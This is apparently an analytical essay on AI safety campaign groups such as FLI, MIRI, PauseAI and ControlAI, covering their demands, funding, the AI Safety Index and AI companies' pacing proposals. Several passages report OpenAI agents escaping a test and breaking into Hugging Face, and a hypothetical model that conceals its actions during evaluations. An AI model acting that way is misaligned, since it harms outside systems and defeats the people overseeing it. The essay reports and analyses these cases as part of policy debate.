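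PauseAI UK defends a narrow message on similar grounds. It told potential donors that campaigners have large short-term incentives to water down their demands, and that this is harder for a group with its demand in its name. FLI risked weakening its demands with its broad declaration of March 2026, which won the support of unions and churches that would probably never have marched for a pause.

### Stopping before AGI

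MIRI disagrees with FLI's statement mainly about timing. Suppose a company builds an AGI that equals its best researchers and runs ten thousand copies of it. If the copies do ten years of research in one year, superintelligence could arrive before a legislature had finished debating the AGI. A ban that applies only to superintelligence might then come too late, so MIRI would stop general AI before it can automate AI research.

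FLI's leaders mostly accept this argument. Aguirre put the critical threshold at the same point in 2025, and in 2026 he demanded a halt to recursive self-improvement. The statement is narrower because it had to attract many signatures, so it's a poor guide to how far FLI and MIRI disagree. The two groups still differ on how early to intervene. Aguirre's training cap was a thousand times higher than MIRI's, and he would let a government license AGI below that cap.

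MIRI would also ban research on better algorithms, which none of FLI's five demands would do. PauseAI is closer to MIRI than to FLI on this. It expects that people may one day be able to train a superintelligence for a few thousand dollars, perhaps at home, and would consider limits on publishing new training methods and on making better chips. These measures would restrict far more people than the handful of companies that FLI wants to license.

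### Whether slowing down would help

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI spoke in favour of "pacing" AI development. FLI called this welcome but insufficient. Miotti wrote that slowing the path to superintelligence "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat at hand". He also objected that pacing would hold back AI development in general, which he wants to continue.

Whether he is right about extinction depends on how long researchers need to learn how to control superintelligence. Suppose superintelligence is four years away at the present pace and eight years away at half that pace. Slowing down would prevent a disaster if researchers need six years, but would only postpone it if they need 20. Nobody knows how long they need, so "nothing" is too strong.

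A slower pace would also give Miotti more time to get his ban, which Parliament is unlikely to pass soon. A better argument for his position is that lawmakers may stop worrying once the companies have promised to slow down. FLI's answer seems more sensible if FLI can accept the companies' offer without easing the pressure on governments, but no developer adopted the voluntary pause it asked for in 2023.

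### A treaty for everyone or a coalition of the strong

The groups also disagree about which countries need to take part. PauseAI's treaty needs the signature of every UN member, so any government could block it. ControlAI's Miotti rejects a global regulator and wants a "coalition of strong countries" to ban superintelligence at home and prevent others from building it, through bilateral agreements, deterrence and the West's control of the chip supply. His plan could start sooner, but China might see it as Amodei's entente strategy with a different purpose.

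MIRI compares its agreement to a defensive alliance, and Abecassis cites former enemies who joined forces against an urgent common threat. MIRI's treaty gives American and Chinese inspectors equal power to approve training runs. This should reassure China more than Miotti's plan would, provided both governments fear superintelligence more than they fear each other. Aguirre's 2025 plan, in which the United States would act first and then negotiate with China, falls between the two.

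### Grants and shared supporters

Goldman reported in April 2026 that FLI was PauseAI's largest single funder. The next month, the Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) recorded a $200,000 grant to Elmore's organization, PauseAI US, to spread the message "Don't build powerful AI systems until we know how to keep them safe." PauseAI and PauseAI US are separate bodies, so Goldman may have been referring to other funding. The grant is less than 1% of what FLI gave to other charities in 2025, but it is large for a protest group. By comparison, PauseAI UK reported raising about £13,000 from individual donors in two months.

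There is little evidence that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) has funded ControlAI or MIRI. FLI's *2025 Grants* lists neither group, though it covers only some of that year's grants. Longterm Wiki's *General Support of AI Impacts* records $341,000 from FLI and Tallinn in 2023, but MIRI received that money on behalf of AI Impacts, a forecasting project, and it did not pay for MIRI's campaign for a halt. MIRI and FLI have also shared a donor. Buterin gave MIRI several million dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021, the same year he made a much larger gift to FLI.

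The groups support each other's campaigns more openly. The website for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* shows the logos of FLI, ControlAI and PauseAI at the top. MIRI's logo is not there, but the site shows only a fraction of the endorsing organizations. Mary Robinson, who signed FLI's 2025 statement, also endorses ControlAI. So does Aguirre, who wrote on ControlAI's website that if people are going to build superintelligent AI, they need to ensure that it is safe. His wording leaves open the possibility of building it, which ControlAI's slogan rules out.

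### Do the others make FLI look moderate?

Campaigners sometimes hope for what sociologists call a radical flank effect, in which a more extreme group makes theirs look reasonable by comparison. PauseAI could help FLI in this way, because an official who refuses to stop all frontier training might accept a ban on superintelligence as a compromise. Nobody appears to have tested this for AI. A pollster could do so by showing PauseAI's demand to half of a random sample before asking everyone about FLI's.

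The available evidence gives little support to the idea that more radical groups make FLI look moderate. Krishnan, the White House adviser, called FLI's 2025 statement a "Stop AI" letter even though such groups were already campaigning. In FLI's poll that autumn, an immediate pause was as popular as delaying superhuman AI until it is proven safe or never building it. The questions were too different for a strict comparison, but respondents don't seem to have regarded a pause as the extreme option.

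Association with more radical groups can also do harm. In April 2026 a 20-year-old man allegedly tried to firebomb Altman's house. PauseAI condemned the attack. It said that he was never a member and that none of the 34 messages he had posted on its public chat server explicitly called for violence. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher critical of these groups, told Goldman that talk of imminent extinction can radicalize anxious young people even without a call for violence, and she named Yudkowsky as an example. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing violent groups with those that want regulation or a pause.

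Elmore says she had already expelled two activists from PauseAI who wanted to break the law in protest, and who went on to found Stop AI. Fortune still put both groups in one headline about the attack. If reporters and voters struggle to tell PauseAI from Stop AI, FLI can't count on them to notice how its demands differ from those of a group it funds.

FLI is even less likely to look moderate beside ControlAI. Miotti wants companies to keep developing every kind of AI short of superintelligence, whereas Aguirre now wants them to guarantee a system's safety before they develop it.

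## From working with AI companies to opposing them

Aguirre now wants governments to decide whether AI companies may develop their systems, but FLI began by inviting those companies to its conferences. The first conference, in Puerto Rico in 2015, brought together AI researchers from universities and industry. Many researchers signed the open letter on AI safety that FLI circulated there, as did Musk, who co-founded OpenAI later that year. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017) calls the Asilomar meeting a sequel to Puerto Rico and reports that over 1,500 people had signed the Asilomar principles by the end of January 2017.

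Yann LeCun, who then ran AI research at Facebook (now Meta), was one of them. In 2018 DeepMind's three founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, signed FLI's letter calling for laws against lethal autonomous weapons. Neither text asked a company to stop developing AI. FLI co-founder Krakovna has also worked at DeepMind as a research scientist.

### Company signatures in 2017, 2023 and 2025

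FLI publishes a total for each letter but doesn't break it down by employer. Counting from the listed names would also be unreliable, since in 2023 somebody signed the pause letter as LeCun without his consent. The record is clearer for company leaders. In 2017 LeCun signed the principles, and so did the heads of AI at Google and Apple, according to Kiley, who took the principles to California's legislature. Altman attended the conference. In 2023 and again in 2025, none of the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta signed. Some of their staff did, and in 2025 FLI counted researchers from all four companies among the signatories, including Leo Gao of OpenAI.

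Altman and Amodei both signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction two months after the pause letter, so the missing signatures don't show that the executives had stopped worrying about AI. A better explanation is that company leaders could sign the 2017 principles without changing what their companies did, while a pause or a ban would have required them to change it.

Staff signatures are weak evidence of a company's position, and they probably understate how many employees are worried. In July 2026, employees of several AI companies published their own letter about slowing down. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories on the first day and found that 267 of the 1,134 had withheld their names. A letter that publishes every name would miss people like them. The public has continued to sign the Future of Life Institute's call for a ban, for which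 the institute now lists 134,015 signatures.

FLI also became less interested in meeting with the companies. It left their leaders out of the New Orleans meeting in 2026, and its Pro-Human Assembly in Washington later that year gathered more than 650 people whom FLI describes as "leaders & advocates". By then, FLI's leaders had become much more critical of the companies' motives. In 2023 FLI wrote that the labs would like to pause but felt pressure to keep up with each other. In *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap*, Tegmark (2024) described an arms race "driven by corporate profits, not what's best for people around the world". In Hardin's press release for the 2025 statement, Aguirre accused AI corporations of racing to build AI "designed to replace people".

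### The AI Safety Index

In late 2024 FLI began to grade the companies. Its first report card covered six of them, and the fourth edition, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers nine. FLI argues that competition may lead companies to put profit before safety. It wants the Index to counter this by making their practices easy to compare and creating "reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

Seven outside experts grade the companies. FLI gives them a file of evidence on each company, drawn from public documents, research papers, test results, news reports and the company's answers to a survey. The evidence covers 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment (6 indicators), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4), and information sharing (10). The experts give each company a letter grade in each domain, rather than marking each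 indicator, and decide for themselves how much weight each piece of evidence deserves. FLI then averages their grades and keeps the individual ones confidential.

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | D |
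| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

The letter grades exaggerate some of the differences. FLI uses the American scale, on which a C+ starts at 2.3 and a D+ at 1.3, so OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 and Meta earned its D+ by the same margin. OpenAI's fall and Meta's rise could reflect very small changes in the experts' opinions. The gap between the top three and the rest is much larger and probably means more.

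The second edition, in July 2025, ranked OpenAI ahead of Google DeepMind, according to the headline of Hardin (2025), *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*. *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025) reported that the third edition found major companies' practices "far short of emerging global standards". Existential safety was already a weak point, and Kulp (2025), in *It’s ‘kind of jarring’*, reported that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had earned some of the worst grades possible.

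In the latest edition, FLI reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their systems approached certain danger levels. Some made the pledge depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

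#### How independent are the graders?

FLI calls the panel independent, and its members work at universities or at their own organizations. But several of them share FLI's aims. Stuart Russell advised on the pause letter and signed the 2025 statement. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, which was called Encode Justice when it and FLI wrote the 2023 letter on licensing. Encode has also received money from FLI, according to an article on MEXC. OpenAI subpoenaed Encode in August 2025, less than a year before Revanur graded OpenAI as a member of the panel.

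A single grader has limited influence. If six of the seven graders gave a company a C in every domain and the seventh gave it an F, its score would fall from 2.0 to about 1.7, or from a C to a C-. OpenAI still finished second, so the panel as a whole doesn't seem to have been hostile to it. But FLI keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether any grader treated a company unfairly. Publishing the grades without names would reveal any outlying grade, though readers might guess who gave it.

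No company appears to have published a detailed objection to the method. Companies could object that they can lose marks for keeping information private, even if they handle risks well. Information sharing is a separate domain, and the experts rely on what companies disclose in all the others. FLI does let companies explain unpublished practices in a survey and provides an address for corrections, and the experts give written reasons for their grades. A Chinese company could also object that a Western nonprofit would favour American firms, but the panel includes Yi Zeng of Renmin University, and FLI says that the grades of Alibaba and Z.ai largely reflect China's regulation, so the panel gave them some credit for rules they had to follow.

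A more serious weakness is that the Index grades precautions, which may not work. OpenAI came first for risk assessment because it tested its models broadly and involved many outside testers. FLI stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. The next month, OpenAI lost control of one of its tests, and its agents broke into Hugging Face.

#### Grading companies it wants to restrain

The Future of Life Institute also recommends improvements to each company and says some would take only modest effort. It wants Anthropic to restore its pledge to pause and to replace qualitative danger thresholds with numerical ones. It wants OpenAI to end its leaders' power to overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group, and Google DeepMind to specify who can halt a release independently of its executives.

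These recommendations are for a company that will continue its work, so they fit awkwardly with FLI's call for a ban. Anthropic could follow every one, raise its grade and keep working towards superintelligence. It could also advertise its first place to customers who don't see its D+ for existential safety. FLI can reply that better precautions are useful until a ban passes, and that legislators can hold the company to a published pledge.

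So far the pressure has had little visible effect. Of the eight companies in the last two editions of the Index, one improved its overall grade, four did worse and three stayed the same. The companies might have done worse without the Index, and experts may demand more as AI becomes more capable. Russell thought the companies had gone backwards and said they were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". If he is right, the Index is better evidence for FLI's argument that safety needs legal force than for its hope that companies will improve safety to protect their reputations.

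### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed FLI for information. The Verge's report *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* lists FLI among at least seven nonprofits that had disclosed receiving subpoenas. The others included Encode, the San Francisco Foundation and Ekō, which soon after collected signatures for FLI's proposed ban. All the subpoenas were part of a lawsuit in which Musk was trying to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

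The nonprofits called the demands too broad and thought OpenAI was trying to intimidate its critics. Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, gave the most detailed account. He said an officer delivered a subpoena to his home. The Decoder reports that he said OpenAI wanted his messages to California lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees about SB 53, a state law on AI transparency that Encode had helped to draft. He believed the company was using the Musk case as a "pretext" and wanted to imply that Musk was behind all its critics.

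According to Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, played down the subpoenas as routine fact-finding. OpenAI suspected that Musk was supporting the groups that opposed its restructuring. Encode had filed a brief in Musk's case and had taken money from FLI, where Musk was an adviser.

OpenAI had a plausible reason to question FLI. Musk had donated to FLI and advised it, so a lawyer preparing for a case against him would want to know whether he was directing its work. That doesn't explain why OpenAI needed Encode's messages about a state law, so Calvin's suspicion is reasonable too. But his account concerns the subpoenas to Encode and himself, and OpenAI may have asked FLI different questions. OpenAI can't have been retaliating for the call to prohibit superintelligence, because news of the subpoenas came out a week before FLI launched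 the call.

FLI has since become involved in other people's lawsuits. In August 2026 it launched Exhibit AI, a free website that tracks more than 200 cases over harm from AI. FLI's *Dangerously close* says the site is intended for lawyers, researchers, journalists and people harmed by AI. By November FLI had filed an amicus brief, a submission from a non-party, in the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI. FLI had often called for AI companies to be liable for harm, and the website could help injured people use existing liability rules.

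### Calls to slow down from inside the companies

While FLI was turning to the courts, several companies began to use arguments it had made in 2023. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* reports that in June 2026 OpenAI called for an international organization that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". According to FLI's summary, Anthropic warned the same month of massive risks from recursive self-improvement and urged companies to consider slowing down or pausing.

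FLI called Anthropic's warning an "echo" of the pause letter, and pointed out that nobody had heeded the letter. Aguirre was friendlier, saying that companies were recognizing the need for a slowdown "both publicly and privately", that this "should give everyone hope", and that FLI would work with anyone who agreed. But FLI later publicized a group of prominent people who condemned Anthropic for a "reckless race", and its year-end newsletter covered a backlash against the company's stock-market listing.

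#### The employees' letter

On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter about slowing down AI. A day later Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Amodei, who had signed none of FLI's calls for a halt. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark later put the total at about 1,337.

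The letter's signatories ask for much less than FLI did in 2023. They want the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. According to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), society may need "the option to buy time". Nobody would have to slow down until that option was used, and the letter doesn't specify who would decide to use it. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government.

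Its reasoning is nonetheless close to FLI's. The employees write that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which is why FLI had wanted all the labs to pause together. They also write that the world lacks the tools to control the pace. FLI had recommended some of those tools, such as government monitoring of data centres, three years earlier, in April 2023.

OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company. It said in a statement quoted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that "at some point in the future" AI might accelerate so fast that the world would need to pace it. OpenAI still placed that point in the future more than three years after using the words "at some point" in the 2023 statement that FLI answered in its pause letter.

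*The most urgent warning shot yet* (2026), a newsletter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), said the employees' letter seemed "like another step in the right direction". It also carried a call for lawmakers to go further, on the grounds that a verifiable pause was "technically feasible and politically popular". FLI's own polling gives some support to the claim of popularity. The claim of feasibility is harder to reconcile with the letter, since its signatories were asking the government to help develop the tools that a verifiable pause would need.

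#### Amodei's essay

Politicians also pressed the companies. On 4 September, in an appeal from the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI asked the labs to work together to remove the risk of a catastrophe. Eight days later, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. LBC's *Tech giants pledge action after AI chief urges slowdown* (2026) sets out his three steps. First, companies would give independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to their systems. Firms in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards, and governments would cooperate internationally. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

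Altman agreed and promised the same access. Musk wrote "Dario is right" but did not explicitly commit xAI to outside evaluators. Hassabis, now Google DeepMind's chairman, linked the essay to his own proposal for an industry-wide body that would test models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown.

In 2023, Amodei had not thought a slowdown made much sense. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports his explanation that models at that time could not act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. Now they could, and researchers could study their failures. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached "critical levels" could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well. The Hugging Face break-in had done little damage, but The American Conservative's *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* reports his warning that a more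 capable swarm of agents, no better aligned, could have caused a catastrophe.

This is a fair argument about research, since a safety team can learn more from a year with a capable, badly behaved agent than from a year with GPT-4. It is weaker about institutions, because treaties, inspectors and secure chips take years to put in place, and governments can begin that work before the dangerous models exist.

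Aguirre gave FLI's clearest response to the talk of pacing in his 24 September statement on the United Nations speeches. He welcomed the talk but still demanded licences, criminal liability and a halt to self-improving AI.

#### The companies' own pauses

According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, OpenAI had already paused training on its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, for a little more than two weeks in August before releasing it to a limited set of users. It also held back its largest planned training run while it put new safeguards in place. Anthropic also halted some training.

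In 2023, FLI had asked for a public, verifiable pause of at least six months by all key actors. OpenAI's pause was public, but it lasted only about two weeks, its competitors did not have to join, and OpenAI decided for itself when to resume. The pause did show that a leading company can stop training briefly and stay in business, which some critics of the pause letter had doubted. Aguirre still demanded an enforced halt the next month, so he evidently did not regard the companies' pauses as a substitute.

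### Outside evaluators or licences

The companies' plan can start at once. Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for legislation. Nobody has to define superintelligence first, and a company can slow down in proportion to the danger it finds. An evaluator with an employee's access could also see how a company uses models it never sells, including to automate its own research. The public would keep getting new medicines and better software while the safety work caught up. For anyone who thinks AI's benefits are large and its dangers are manageable with a little more time, this plan is better than a ban.

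FLI's best argument is that an evaluator can find a danger without being able to stop it. Suppose evaluators at one company find that a new model conceals its actions in three of every 100 tests. They tell the company's managers, who know that a rival plans to release a similar model next month. The promise of access does not oblige the managers to delay. Under Aguirre's scheme, the company would need a licence, and a regulator who read the same report could refuse it, whatever the rival was planning. The company also could not weaken this rule later, the way four companies weakened their promises to pause.

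Amodei concedes part of this in his plan. He asked for exemptions from antitrust law because companies that agreed to slow their products could be prosecuted as a cartel. Altman was less concerned. If Amodei is right, the companies can take only their first step alone and need legislation for the second. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade at over 10% and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for keeping a superintelligence aligned with human interests. His statement helps explain why FLI wants a guarantee before development.

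Slow legislation is a problem for both sides. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* criticizes Amodei for wanting transparency rules first and binding rules later even though he expects powerful AI within a year or two. California passed SB 53, a fairly light transparency law, almost three years after ChatGPT launched. In September Amodei warned that AI might be able to take over large parts of the internet within six to 12 months. A licensing law that took as long as SB 53 would arrive well after that. This supports both starting with evaluators now and FLI's demand that legislators stop treating binding rules as a later stage.

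David Sacks, a technology investor, and other commentators questioned Amodei's motives. Amodei's company, Anthropic, is a leading AI developer, and a slowdown could protect its position. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, backed outside evaluators but warned that a handful of companies must not control the technology. Licensing could also concentrate control, because large companies can pay for the required safety studies and small ones may not be able to. FLI could limit this effect by exempting weaker systems, as Aguirre did in 2025.

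Companies could accept evaluators now while governments prepare licences, and FLI's Brakel has endorsed on-site inspectors as a first step. Altman's support for a federal framework suggests some companies would also accept binding rules. But Altman wants consistent requirements for companies that continue to develop frontier AI, whereas Aguirre wants development to wait until a company can guarantee its system is safe.

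## Explanations for the change

FLI's leaders say they took a harder line mainly because AI advanced faster than people expected and the companies building it would not hold themselves back. They say much less about FLI's own money and staff, so the argument that these also influenced the change relies mostly on dates and financial accounts.

Aguirre gave his fullest account in a podcast interview with Filan (2025). He said FLI started out as "a more academic group" that funded research and brought people together, and did more advocacy from the pause letter onward. FLI had taken strong positions before, against nuclear and autonomous weapons, but he thought those positions were "less directly contrary to the aims of the major companies".

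| Explanation | Who gives it | What should have happened if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| AI advanced faster than FLI expected | Tegmark and Aguirre | FLI asked for more soon after a surprising advance, and aimed at the kind of AI that had surprised it |
| Companies would not cooperate voluntarily | Tegmark and Aguirre | FLI turned to governments after companies refused a request |
| The 2021 gift freed FLI from other donors | FLI claims the independence; the effect on its demands is an inference | FLI grew bolder soon after the gift, on matters where earlier donors had held it back |
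| New staff and leaders wanted stronger demands | An inference | The people changed before the demands did |
| Public opinion made stronger demands viable | Partly Tegmark; otherwise an inference | Opinion moved first, and FLI asked for what the public already wanted |

### Faster progress than expected

Aguirre told Filan that when he and Tegmark founded FLI in 2014, AGI was "clearly decades away" and the subject was "pleasantly abstract". He said this more than ten years later, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast written at the time, but it fits the Asilomar principles of 2017, which put superintelligence under longer-term issues.

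| Date | Speaker | When AGI might arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 2014, as recalled in February 2025 | Aguirre | Decades away |
| September 2023 | Tegmark | Cited a forecast of 2026, with superintelligence within a year of that; said he did not know himself |
| March 2025 | Aguirre | A 50% chance "in a couple of years" |
| July 2026 | Tegmark | Not here yet; most company leaders expected it between 2026 and 2028 |

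Tegmark made the 2023 statement to Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*. Aguirre gave his estimate on FLI's podcast, in *Keep the Future Human (with Anthony Aguirre)* (Future of Life Institute, 2025). He used an unusual definition, under which AGI arrives once AI systems improve measurably every week or faster, so the four entries don't all refer to the same event.

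By far the largest revision came between 2014 and 2023. The pause letter, published about a week after GPT-4's release, fits it well. Tegmark told Albergotti that AI had progressed "a lot faster than many had expected".

Surprise at the speed of AI explains the later demands less well. Six months after the letter, Tegmark said that progress since then had been "about as expected". Over the next three years, the dates he and Aguirre gave moved slightly later, from 2026 to about 2027 or 2028. FLI still went from asking for a six-month pause to asking for a ban, so surprise can't be the whole reason.

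Tegmark's own measurements also suggest a slightly later date for AGI than most company leaders gave. In Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, he cites a paper he co-wrote that put GPT-4 at 27% of the way to AGI and GPT-5 at 57%. OpenAI released the two models 29 months apart, so the gain was about one percentage point a month. At that rate, a model would reach 100% in early 2029. But two data points are a weak basis for a projection, and GPT-5 was almost a year old when he spoke.

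Expecting AGI in two years rather than 30 can justify stronger measures, because there is no time to wait to see whether good norms take hold. But short timelines alone don't explain why FLI turned from companies to governments. Treaties and licensing laws take years, so short timelines would favor quicker remedies.

A general belief that AGI was close probably influenced FLI more than any exact forecast. Aguirre also co-founded Metaculus, a forecasting site, partly to help FLI plan. He told Filan that it had been "surprisingly little" use to FLI, because its figures rarely surprised him and a change from 70% to 80% almost never alters a decision. He did think it mattered to AI safety work whether forecasters expected AGI in 2030 or 2035.

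Fast progress would be less alarming if research on control kept up, so the argument for a ban also depends on that research lagging behind. In June 2025 Tegmark said that people were "much closer to figuring out how to build this stuff" than to figuring out how to control it, according to Lifeboat's *Max Tegmark* (2025). He had made the same argument against Amodei the previous autumn.

The 2026 demands seem to respond more to a change in what AI does than to its speed. In July 2025 Aguirre told Clearer Thinking that developers had largely solved generality but not autonomy, the property that worried him most. A year later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Tegmark told Democracy Now! that passive chatbots were "so yesterday" and called the break-in a "canary in the coal mine". FLI had already asked the White House in March 2025 for a moratorium on systems that could escape human control,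 so the demand for a halt didn't originate with the break-in.

### The failure of voluntary cooperation

Aguirre made this argument most plainly in the March 2025 podcast. "Nobody paused, right? They could have paused. We asked them. They said no," he told the Future of Life Institute's interviewer. He concluded that somebody else had to step in, "almost certainly the government".

He attributed the refusal to competition rather than bad intentions, since a company that held back a dangerous model would know that a less careful rival was going ahead. He called it "laughable" to expect companies to pause as the prize grew larger and closer. Many of the companies' founders had worried about AI safety for years, and he suspected that many employees would press a button that delayed AGI by five or ten years if they could do so in secret.

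Eleven months later, in February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause. Anthropic had been among the companies most likely to keep such a promise, so the removal is good evidence for Aguirre's view of the incentives. But it came too late to explain most of FLI's demands. FLI had called for a prohibition in October 2025, and its coalition had ratified the Pro-Human principles in New Orleans in late January 2026. The removal could at most have influenced the demands of September 2026, which Aguirre explained by pointing to companies losing control of their products.

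The timing of the failed pause fits the change in FLI's demands, but it is less clear that the failure changed anyone's mind there. Tegmark told Albergotti that he was "never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause". If so, he learned little from the companies' refusal. He said this after the six months had run out, when it was convenient to claim low expectations, but his account is supported by FLI's publication of recommendations for binding laws only three weeks after the letter, before it could have known how the companies would finally respond.

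FLI also wanted regulation well before 2023. According to FLI's *Our history*, the institute published an open letter in June 2020 urging the European Commission to plan for future AI capabilities and stand firm against industry lobbying. In March 2022 Tegmark testified to the European Parliament about regulating general-purpose AI. These were requests for rules rather than a halt, but they show that FLI was already appealing to governments and wary of the industry a year before it asked the labs to pause.

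Cooperation among the labs also broke down gradually, which may have mattered more to FLI than their response to one letter. FLI originally worked by bringing people together at meetings. Aguirre told Filan that the heads of the labs used to be "smiling and agreeing with each other" at such meetings, but some were now "bitter rivals and at some level enemies". In 2023 Tegmark called their competition a "race to the bottom", according to The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter"*. Once the leaders no longer trusted each other, a conference could achieve much less, and FLI needed another method whether or not it had lost faith in the companies.

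### The 2021 gift

Buterin expected FLI to raise only $10–25 million from the cryptocurrency he gave it, according to Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?*, but FLI cashed out around $500 million, enough to cover almost 11 years of spending at its 2025 level. On its finances page, FLI says the gift was unconditional and helps guarantee its independence to pursue its mission "without compromise".

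FLI has hardly needed other donors since. In 2023 it took in $624,714, including $600,000 from one person, and Buterin's money covered the rest of its costs, according to InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute*. FLI's *Statements of Financial Position* list total assets of only $1.8 million at the end of that year, but it presumably kept most of the endowment in a related organization.

FLI announced a $25 million grant programme on existential risks in 2021, and the pause letter came about two years after the gift. If the gift had freed FLI to say what it already thought, a hard demand should have followed within months. An open letter is also one of the cheapest things a campaign can produce, and FLI had published several when it had much less money.

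FLI's earlier donors would probably not have objected to the change. Musk had himself proposed a compulsory pause in 2017, and Tallinn supported the 2023 letter. FLI had also campaigned for prohibitions before the gift. In 2017 it organized 3,700 scientists in support of the United Nations treaty banning nuclear weapons, and in 2018 it published its pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. As Aguirre pointed out, however, neither campaign threatened AI companies as directly as the pause did.

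Buterin's gift made much more campaigning possible. In 2025 FLI spent over nine times as much on media and outreach as its entire income for 2023. The gift also meant that FLI didn't need more money from Buterin, its largest donor. He publicly criticized its political campaigning in March 2026, and six months later FLI was demanding licences and criminal liability. It might have hesitated if it had still needed his funding.

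### Staff and leadership

The founders still make up FLI's whole board, so turnover among its leaders can't explain much. Aguirre and Tegmark changed titles, but Clearer Thinking still listed Aguirre as executive director in July 2025. By then FLI had already asked for the six-month pause, backed a moratorium on superintelligence and proposed another to the White House. Aguirre became president after that, but in 2023 he had already set out his own case for preventing AGI.

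Aguirre may have influenced FLI more by giving it his time. In 2025 he told Filan that he now ran FLI "pretty much full-time", although he kept his professorship. A full-time director can more easily respond to a new model within a week than a part-time one can.

FLI now has 20 policy staff, who have clearly affected how it presents its demands, as Van Beek did in his advice to a Republican White House. It's much harder to show that they made the demands stricter. The hiring could be a result of the change, since an organization that has decided to campaign will hire campaigners. Aguirre's essays propose stricter measures than most of what his policy staff have published, which suggests the push for strong demands came mainly from the founders.

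### Public opinion

Tegmark thought in 2023 that many people were privately anxious about AI but kept quiet for fear of looking like "Luddite scaremongers". He told Albergotti that his main goal with the pause letter was to make the conversation feel safe. He said that opinion polls had "really changed after the letter" and that two thirds of Americans now wanted some kind of pause, though he didn't name the poll. If he was right, public opinion changed after FLI's first hard demand, so the change can't have caused that demand.

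The timing is similar for the later demands. FLI polled Americans about superhuman AI less than three weeks before it launched the call for a prohibition, when it had already supported a moratorium for well over a year. It polled voters in February 2026, after the New Orleans meeting had ratified the Pro-Human principles. In both cases FLI seems to have used the poll mainly to promote a demand it had already chosen.

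Public opinion is a better explanation for what FLI added in 2026. Its earlier demands included little about companion chatbots, children or human relationships. A campaigner who wanted votes, or the support of unions and churches, would put these subjects ahead of extinction. So the public and FLI's new allies probably broadened its programme, but there is little sign that they made its position on superintelligence stricter.

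### Did the aims stay the same?

FLI's mission statement is loose enough to cover almost any demand, so its stability is weak evidence that FLI's aims never changed. In March 2022, a year before the pause letter, Wikipedia's entry *Future of Life Institute* described FLI's purpose as steering transformative technologies "to benefit life" and reducing the extreme, large-scale risks they pose. The mission statement is almost the same today.

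The earlier campaigns on weapons are better evidence. In 2017, FLI sought to prohibit technologies it considered too dangerous to leave to voluntary restraint. On this view, it moved advanced AI into that category once AGI seemed close. The comparison has limits, since FLI began by welcoming progress in AI for benefits, such as curing diseases, that it never expected from nuclear weapons.

Buterin, the best-placed critic, thinks FLI changed. He says that in 2021 it showed him a plan to reduce all the major existential risks, including those from biology, nuclear weapons and AI, and to promote peace and help people find out what is true. In CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety*, he says it later pivoted to cultural and political action. FLI told him that AGI had changed the situation since 2021 and that it had to counter the lobbying money of large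 AI companies. Its leaders give a similar explanation in public, and Buterin doesn't accuse them of hiding another motive. He objects to the method, which he fears could lead to authoritarian rules, such as a ban on open-source AI or government backing for a single approved company.

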